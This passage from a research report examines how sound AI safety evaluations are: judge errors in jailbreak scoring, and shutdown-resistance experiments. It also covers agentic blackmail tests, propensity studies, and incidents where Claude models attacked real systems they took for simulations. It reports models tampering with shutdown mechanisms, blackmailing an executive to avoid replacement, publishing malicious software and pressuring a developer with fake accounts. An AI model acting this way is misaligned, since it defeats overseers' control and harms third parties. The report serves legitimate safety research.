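For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, the true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the error rates from a sample of replies that people have labelled. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the denominator is then close to zero. Reusing one labelled sample for several models also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. Correcting system A's rate with system B's error rates would give (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, roughly half the true value.

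### Do judges give credit for useless answers?

Early jailbreak papers often reported success rates near 100%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that the usual scoring methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. One reason was that attacks that got past a model's safety training and stopped it from refusing also tended to make it less capable, so its answers got worse.

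In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss using questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. Every attack they tested got the models to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. An attack that lowers accuracy that much still counts as a success if the criterion is whether the model answers, even though it has largely failed to get useful help.

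The 96.0% and 2.7% at the start of this section come from an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. Nguyen and colleagues' first judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, following Souly and colleagues' instructions. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In another test, they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the language model, while one author's informal reading gave about 42%. The tests used small models and few requests, but the gap between judges is too wide to ignore.

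AI judges sometimes flag a reply as unsafe even though the model refused. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio models, compares an AI judge's verdicts on 500 replies with labels from people who hadn't seen those verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe replies and missed 3 unsafe ones. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as advice on prevention. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that judges also overrate the harm in replies that promise a step-by-step guide but don't provide one.

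*JailMeter* (2026) provides a real case for the formula. People had labelled 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks, or 22%. The judging method from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, was 79.7% accurate on them. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught 59 of the 73 and wrongly flagged 53 others. It would therefore have reported 112 successes, or 34%. (A judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate on the same replies.)

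Researchers still disagree about how bad judges are in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes from 6,642 human labels that four common judges do little better than chance on attacked models' replies. In one of its examples, the attack with the highest reported success rate has the lowest after correction for false alarms. That attack tries many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply a judge rates most harmful, so it also picks up replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. But the human labels cover only replies that another judge had already flagged. This leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to judge, so the near-chance result applies to a hard subset.

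*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods of judging jailbreaks on two human-labelled collections, one of which included refusals. The best method, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was 92.3% and 95.2% accurate on the two collections, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Another method was 85.5% accurate on the JailMeter replies, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real.

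Good judges therefore exist, but it is still easy to choose a bad one carelessly. Even the lowest of Mu's false positive rates is higher than the 1.4% break rate that Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra. Judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which are most of what a safe model gives, but anyone measuring rates this low has to check that.

Very large differences are harder to explain by errors in judging. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. If the models were equally safe, the judge would have had to flag nearly every reply from one and almost none from the others, which is hard to believe. But the figures cover only one technique, and models trained against it would look better here than under a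 new attack.

### When a low rate hides danger

Judges also miss harmful replies. Nguyen and colleagues' trained classifier found no successes for the story attack on any of the three models, while the language-model judge gave the same attack a success rate of 37.3%. At least one was badly wrong or measured something else. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about AI agents that handle transactions rather than about jailbreaks, shows how little a low score can mean. Its judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge raised no false alarms and reported defects in 10% of cases, the true share of cases with defects would be about 50%. Even if it reported none, the true share could still be large.

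The attacks in a test may be weaker than those a model will face. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the best single version of an attack fails on some requests where other versions of the same attack succeed. A developer who fixes only the failures found by that one version leaves the others unfixed. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, says a key difficulty for benchmarks is that models increasingly withstand known, fixed attacks. A low rate may then mean that the developer had already seen the test's attacks.

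Requests can also be too easy to refuse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines two popular sets of harmful requests and finds them full of blunt phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that even unskilled criminals would rarely use. A model could score well by learning to react to these phrases, without recognising a harmful purpose expressed in ordinary language. A request list can therefore inflate the attack success rate by including harmless items, or lower it by including unrealistically obvious ones.

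CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows how a tester can reduce some of these problems. CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public agent-hijacking attacks for each model, task and route of attack. It chose the attacks on one set of scenarios and measured their success rates on another, so lucky results in the first set did not inflate the measured rates. A private attack might still succeed more often.

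### What one verified break proves

Many red teamers would reply that these objections miss the purpose of their work, which is to find vulnerabilities. One harmful reply is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. It doesn't matter how many other attempts failed, whether the requests were a fair sample or how a biased judge scored the other replies. If a model has given someone working instructions for a serious crime, its developer has a vulnerability to fix.

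A single successful attack shows that a failure is possible, as Chouldechova and colleagues agree. They criticize attack success rates used for comparisons, but exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". They also value such work for finding dangers nobody had thought to test for. The argument for counting a single success is strongest where it would do great harm, as with biological weapons, because a developer can't dismiss the result by pointing out that it took 400 tries.

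But someone with the right knowledge has to confirm that the request was harmful and that the reply gives real help with it. The 31 replies that only translated the request would fail this check, as would an answer about adult dating apps. The tester should also record the test conditions, because a break that required disabling the safeguards proves little about the product customers use.

One successful attack doesn't show how often a model fails or whether another model is safer. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, which is strong evidence that none was immune but doesn't help a buyer choose among them. For that, the buyer needs each model's attack success rate, with all the conditions above.

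Failed attacks do not prove that a model is safe. After 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed in one case, Willison (2026) noted that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance is unlikely to be above about 0.05%, because at that rate all 6,000 attempts would fail only roughly 5% of the time (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to the kinds of attack already tried.

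Testers can also report how serious a verified break is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The research group FAR.AI measures the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions. Because the cost depends on the number of attempts, the main result reflects that number, but someone still has to decide which replies count as a break.

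## Does resisting shutdown in a test show a drive or an unclear instruction?

The shutdown tests are poor evidence that AI models have a drive to survive. Clearer instructions reduced interference with shutdown, and one version eliminated it in three leading models of 2025. But some models interfered even when clearly told to allow the shutdown, and that is a model error whatever the cause.

### The test

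Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the first results of its shutdown tests in 2025. It placed each model in an isolated computer environment and asked it to solve simple maths problems, which the model requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut the computer down. It could make the request and leave the task unfinished, or it could tamper with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

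In those runs, nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown. It had an instruction to finish the problems and a notice that the computer was about to shut down, but no guidance on which took priority. Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered with the shutdown in some runs.

Critics objected that the instructions now contradicted each other, since a model can't both finish its task and let the computer stop. Palisade answered with four clearer prompts. In the mildest, it asked the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and in the strongest, it added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown mechanism. With the mildest prompt, codex-mini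 did so in 47% of runs.

The journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, but rates differed greatly between models, and small changes in the prompt had large effects.

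Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. This is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, because OpenAI trains its models to rank system prompt instructions above the user's requests.

### Google DeepMind's re-examination

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who study what goes on inside models, built a similar environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. Their version told the model to keep requesting tasks until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers together. The third task came with a warning that the next request would trigger a shutdown, so complying meant losing the answers already worked out. They ran 1,000 episodes in each condition:

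| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown ordered only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

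Palisade counted only successful interference, whereas the DeepMind team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance. A model failed the DeepMind team's test if it tried to submit its answers early, tried to save its work, or looked around briefly before complying. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of episodes, and it is less alarming than it would be under Palisade's measure. The stricter measure also makes the 100% compliance results more convincing.

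The model's reasoning suggested why it hesitated. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete the task or at least keep its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be the real puzzle. An AI judge, whose verdicts people partly checked, found this suggestion in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning and in 89% of the much smaller group with one (about 142 of 160).

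The clarified prompt ranked the instructions and also told the model to keep requesting tasks after the shutdown notice. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it interpreted stopping as the way to accept a shutdown. Their measure counted this as non-compliance, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from explaining which action counted as obeying.

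OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, with or without the threat of replacement, in 500 episodes per condition. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task. As with the failed prompt injections in the previous section, seeing no cases doesn't rule out a small true rate, which could be up to about 0.3% after 1,000 episodes and 0.6% after 500.

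The last row of the table is the best evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own continuation would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the maths as before, but none of the three models resisted after finishing. A model that resists only to finish its task would also not resist at that point, because it would have nothing left to finish.

### Why did Palisade's clearer prompts not work as well?

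The two groups had written different prompts. When the DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they were less effective than the team's own prompts. The team concluded that models are very sensitive, perhaps too sensitive, to the wording of instructions. Palisade's strongest prompt states the priority as plainly as DeepMind's, so the difference may lie in the practical guidance about what to do next.

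A small replication supports the DeepMind result. In a one-week project that BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, published after a programme in December 2025, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini 100 times per condition. When asked to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had measured in the same condition. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, the rate fell to zero. The project used Palisade's looser measure and changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the wording of the questions together, so it can't show which change mattered. With only 100 runs, the true rate could also still be up to about 3%.

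The evidence about threats to the model also suggests that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Palisade found that all the models it tested resisted more often when it told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This looks like a survival drive, although Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the story as fiction. In the DeepMind experiment, a similar threat had no effect once the instructions gave the shutdown top priority. Another experimenter rewrote Palisade's prompt to resemble a marking scheme that gave the model points for the shutdown once a notice arrived. Adding the line about never running again then made no appreciable difference.

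### Was the original instruction really unclear?

One critic compared the warned version of the test to a teacher telling a student to take a maths quiz, but to let go of the pen if someone comes to take it. The critic argued that a student who hid the pen would not have misunderstood. The critic accepted that stating which instruction takes priority makes models more reliable, but still found the original resistance strange.

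One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. A player finds the key to the next door, and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle. The maths problems were trivial and the shutdown notice was sudden and dramatic, so a model might reasonably suspect a trick.

This explains Gemini's hesitation, since its reasoning often mentioned this suspicion. It is less persuasive for Palisade's clearer prompts, which settle the only conflict in the test with the words "even if you have not completed the task". The possibility that a puzzle-setter secretly wants something else does not cancel an explicit instruction. Codex-mini's 47% tampering rate therefore reflects model errors, because the question was sound, unlike the badly posed one that produced o3's first 79 cases of tampering.

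OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so Palisade asked the models to explain themselves afterwards. The models often admitted interfering with the shutdown and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, although it had been told the opposite. The models may have invented these explanations afterwards, but the explanations are weak evidence that the models had overlooked the instruction.

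### Does the motive matter?

Critics also argued that the DeepMind team's explanation didn't address their worry about shutdown, which rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal. A model can resist shutdown without caring about its own existence if it has a task and can work out that it can't finish the task when it is off. On this view, a model that disables a shutdown mechanism to complete some arithmetic is showing exactly the reasoning they fear, and adding a special line to the prompt fixes only one example of it.

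The DeepMind researcher answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, developers can also write limits into the prompt and tell the model that they take priority. A model with its own lasting goals would ignore those limits. He called the first kind a powerful and dangerous tool and the second a dangerous agent in its own right.

This reply works only if people can write the limits in general terms. A critic asked whether it would be enough to tell the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent. The researcher thought not, because in such a strange situation the model would not know what the user intended. So someone has to foresee and settle each conflict in advance, which is much harder in ordinary work than in a test with one task and one shutdown. Critics expect the problem to grow as developers train models on longer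 tasks, where models succeed by anticipating obstacles.

The DeepMind team took the shutdown results as evidence of accident risk, in which an unclear instruction leads to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. It considered them only weak evidence of misalignment, in which the model pursues an agenda of its own.

In some of Palisade's results, a model reads a clear instruction, reports it correctly and then does the opposite to finish a task. The instruction wasn't unclear, and the behavior doesn't point to a drive of the model's own, because the task came from the user. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded these models for completing tasks and gave them too little reason to stop. Developers would have to fix that in training, since they can't count on every user to write the right prompt.

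### What ape-language research has to do with it

The shutdown test is one example in a wider argument about research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

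The ape projects began with striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it repeated a request for an orange and had no grammatical structure. Nim might have just kept signing until the food came.

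Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated descriptions. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to get past a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing. A study of cheating at chess included unexpected moves among its "hacks", though these might just have been bad moves.

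Summerfield and colleagues argue that resisting shutdown in a test seems menacing because of the cover story. A model given two contradictory instructions will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. They imagine a model that has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. Nobody would call it a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two, but they consider that result formally equivalent to many published findings.

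The comparison fits o3's first runs, in which nothing ranked the task against the shutdown, but not the prompts that said which came first, because ignoring a stated priority is different from wavering between equal demands. The stakes also matter to the tester, who can reasonably care more about whether a model obeys an order to stop than about its choice of dessert, even if the two errors have the same cause.

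Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies, accepted much of the argument. He agreed that claims about propensity (how readily a model does something unprompted) are worth almost nothing without controls, since a tester can instruct a model to show nearly any tendency. But he thought controls mattered less in red teaming, where one real counterexample is enough to show that a model doesn't always follow its developer's rules.

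Summerfield and colleagues objected to words such as "goal" and "belief". They compared a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. Hubinger rejected the objection and replied that the comparison supports using such words for the character. Users mostly meet one character, the default assistant, so its apparent goals matter for safety even if the underlying network has none.

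Mayne explains in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that money and researchers tend to follow alarming results, so a test that can't separate misalignment from instruction following may draw them away from more serious problems. He grants that frightening demonstrations may attract more resources than they waste, but thinks they also put the field's credibility at risk.

### Blackmail without a conflict of goals

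Contradictory instructions can't explain every result of this kind. In its 2025 agentic misalignment tests, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one condition, most models blackmailed the executive even though Anthropic had given them no explicit goal and had described the replacement as having the same goals.

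Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others distrusted the description of the replacement or declared that self-preservation was critical, and some invented rules that permitted it. Anthropic could not say how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion that the situation was staged, but it suspected a combination.

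Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. Hubinger replied that Anthropic had openly presented it as a stress test, not normal use. Summerfield and colleagues' objection is weaker in the condition without an assigned goal, because the model could have accepted its replacement. Blackmail was wrong on any reading of the situation. The tests therefore found real errors, but they can't show how often such errors would occur in an office.

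### Varying the situation one factor at a time

A later AISI study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), tried to supply the missing controls. The researchers built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six factors were strategic, meaning that they affected whether the behaviour would help the model achieve something. These included a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the users' goal. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and general instructions about how independently to act.

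For each model and scenario, they fitted an equation of this form:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. The equation measures effects as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 9.5% and a rate of 50% to about 67%.

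They then compared how well the two groups of factors predicted behaviour:

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

A is the improvement in prediction from the strategic factors alone, B from the non-strategic factors alone, and C from all twelve together. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the strategic share would be 55%. The measured share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

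Assigned goals and goal conflicts had some of the largest effects, and 92% of their significant effects were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Explicit instructions not to act in ways people would disapprove of also had a large effect. These results are consistent with both sides of the shutdown dispute, since models respond to both goal conflicts and instructions.

The results for action efficacy bear most directly on motive. A model that interferes to bring about an outcome should interfere less when it can't succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that efficacy had only small effects, which is some evidence that the models were responding more to the story than to the consequences. But the cues about efficacy were subtle, and the models may not have noticed them.

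More capable models also tended to react more strongly to goal conflict. The effect was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. When the goals conflicted, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The test counted this as unsanctioned, although checking with the user may be sensible when instructions conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this benign explanation.

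The researchers also describe a problem in designing such tests. Their first scenarios produced almost no bad behaviour, so they adjusted them until some appeared. If a tester makes such adjustments only with a threat to the model present, and then removes the threat, the rate of bad behaviour will probably fall, partly because the tester selected a version that happened to work with the threat. Concluding from this drop that the model wanted to survive would be circular. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. The final scenarios were still unusually provocative, and some models remarked that they might be in a test.

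### When the simulation was real

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests they had been told were simulations. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

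Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about where they were, and their task was to attack. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised this judgement. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

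The questions were badly posed. Besides the false statement about the internet, none of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. Some tasks had also become impossible. One model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of another configuration mistake.

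Clearer instructions would have prevented some of the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the record with small changes and measured how often the model still acted against the company's system:

| Change to the record | Acted against the system |
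|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Added a notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. An explicit prohibition worked, as it did in the DeepMind experiment. But the model's reasoning had included doubts about its authority to attack in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

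Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to blame on the prompt. It published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay, but it later decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated.

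Anthropic tested that belief by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way and had treated 72% as part of the simulation. Some of the gap arises because a model asked directly will give a verdict that it might not state unprompted while working on a task. That doesn't explain why so many of the verdicts were opposite.

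Editing the evidence to show stronger signs of a real system, just before the model committed to the plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It stopped using the original route only when told unmistakably that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. If the model had gone ahead only because it falsely believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

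Reminders about the limits of the task also wore off quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays began partway through an attack, so they may overstate how readily the model would start one.

Anthropic then tested newer models in an artificial version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these runs, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. This time it was right, which makes the rates difficult to interpret.

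Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate incident at AISI, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

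Anthropic found no sign that any model in its four incidents had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions. The incidents would look more like accidents under the DeepMind team's definition, which requires the model to have its own agenda. Anthropic still called them misaligned because the models had disregarded evidence of possible harm when that evidence got in the way of the task. It also considers it dangerous for a model to treat aggressive actions as acceptable whenever it believes it is in a simulation, because the model may be unable to tell whether it is in one.

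This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and it relied heavily on AI graders. Anthropic has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Another experiment suggests the fault was partly in Mythos 5, not only in the exercise. Before releasing the model, Anthropic dropped some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. It later took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more of these tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, that version averaged about 2.8 in the same simulated scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

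## How can an investigator tell a bad question from a bad model?

An investigator can change one thing about the question at a time and check whether the answer changes as expected if the suspected fault is real. Psychologists developed most of these checks while testing children and animals, who often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Competence and performance

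Psychologists distinguish competence, which is the ability itself, from performance, which is what someone manages to do on a particular task. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a later objection in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The babies may know that the toy is there but forget to look, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

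The wording and setting of a question can hide competence too. In another of Piaget's tasks, a child agrees that two rows of counters have the same number. An adult then spreads one row out and asks again, and many young children say the longer row has more. McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974), in *Conservation Accidents*, had a naughty teddy bear disturb the row instead. Far more children then said the number was the same. When an adult deliberately changes something and repeats a question, a child may reasonably think the question is about the change.

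Another explanation for that result is that the teddy distracted the children, so they repeated their first answer. An investigator can test this by having the teddy take a counter away. A child who understands number should say that the rows differ, while a distracted child will still say that they are the same.

Language models show similar gaps. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in which several small models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned to the sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones. But a model's defender can attribute any failure to performance, so the claim needs testing.

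### Testing the question

The easiest check is to have experts answer the question without seeing the answer key or the model's answer. If they give the model's answer, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other or ask for missing information, the question is probably badly posed. If they agree with the key, the question is clear to experts, but the scoring may still be wrong. The experts should also write down their assumptions, because they may share a convention that the question doesn't state.

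Experts can also share a mistake, and AI models used as experts may be especially prone to this because they learn from much the same text. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took some of their reference answers from three models that had agreed independently, then had people verify the answers.

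The investigator can next give people the question in the same format. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that a difference in scores means little unless people and models work under similar constraints. He and Zhou followed this principle in their experiment on fooling images, where they gave people a classifier's list of labels.

Giving people the same questions sometimes suggests that the model is at fault. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis then shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and explained the new order in the question. People did about as well as before, while GPT models did much worse. Since people could answer the new puzzles, unclear wording probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores.

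If people fail too, the question may be badly posed or just hard. Two versions of a test can also look alike but be different tasks. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids, people see colours but models usually get a digit for each colour. On a simpler set of such puzzles, Gemini once proposed a rule based on the numerical properties of the digits, which a person looking at colours could not have thought of.

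An investigator who suspects a particular defect in a question can fix it and leave everything else unchanged. Mitchell gives an example from research on babies. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. A second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When the team moved the bounce to the hindering scene or put it in both, the babies' choices followed the bounce. The first team objected that other details of the new scenes had changed too. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

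If a model passes once the question is repaired, the defect probably caused the earlier failure, unless the repair also gave the model a hint. Adding the missing energy formula to the physics question about spins was a good repair because it left the physics as hard as before. The result of the DeepMind shutdown prompt is harder to interpret because the prompt changed both the priority of the instructions and the explanation of how to comply. If the model still fails after a good repair, the defect can't be the whole explanation.

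An investigator can easily reword a question without changing its meaning, but the results are easy to misread. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions, and asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks. Its accuracy on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. On one benchmark, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 10 points after correction for chance. For Mistral Large 3, the worst tenth fell by as much as 53 points.

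These changes had almost no correlation with how ambiguous the questions were. A single answer that changes after a rewording is therefore very weak evidence that the original question was unclear. The investigator needs to ask each version many times and compare the effect of rewording with the effect of adding irrelevant text. Steady answers don't prove that a question is clear either, because every paraphrase can leave out the same fact.

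A fifth check is to let the model answer "several", "none" or "it can't be determined". This would have helped with the desk photograph and with the electron question that gave no timing data. The test must also include sound questions, or a model that always answers "none" will appear to recognize bad ones. A model can also choose the new option for the wrong reason, as with the CLIP caption that mentioned the word on the label.

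### What can a probe show?

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. A probe may recover the right answer from that activity even when the model gave a wrong one but, as the first section noted, the probe may have calculated the answer itself from the numbers in the question.

One control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success with the real labels reflects the probe's own ability to learn more than what the model represents. Passing this control still doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a network can contain information that no later step uses.

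To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The work on attention heads in CLIP did something close to this, and altering the parts that carried written words made the model better at naming objects. Such interventions can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, so they need controls too. A probe that finds nothing isn't conclusive, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't detect. These methods help locate the cause of a model error once the question has passed the other checks, but they can't show that the question was badly posed.

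### The river-crossing puzzle

A dispute from 2025 shows what these checks can do. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, and near that size the models also began to write less working. The paper concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

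In one puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Models rarely got beyond about five valid moves. The original experiments kept k at 3 even when N was greater than 5. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, pointed out that these larger puzzles have no solution.

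We can check this for six pairs:

1. Whenever the boat has landed and there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because otherwise they would be with someone else's. Each bank then holds only complete pairs.
2. The boat holds three, so the first crossing that leaves agents on both banks puts at most three pairs on the far side.
3. Someone has to bring the boat back. Either all the agents on the far bank return, which undoes the progress, or exactly one complete pair does, because two pairs don't fit. At most two pairs are then on the far side and at least four are on the near side.
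4. The next crossing can take one pair, which restores the earlier position at best, or all the remaining agents at once. There are at least four of them and the boat holds three.

With five pairs, only three agents remain at step 4, so they fit, and the puzzle can be solved. With a boat that holds four, any number of pairs can cross.

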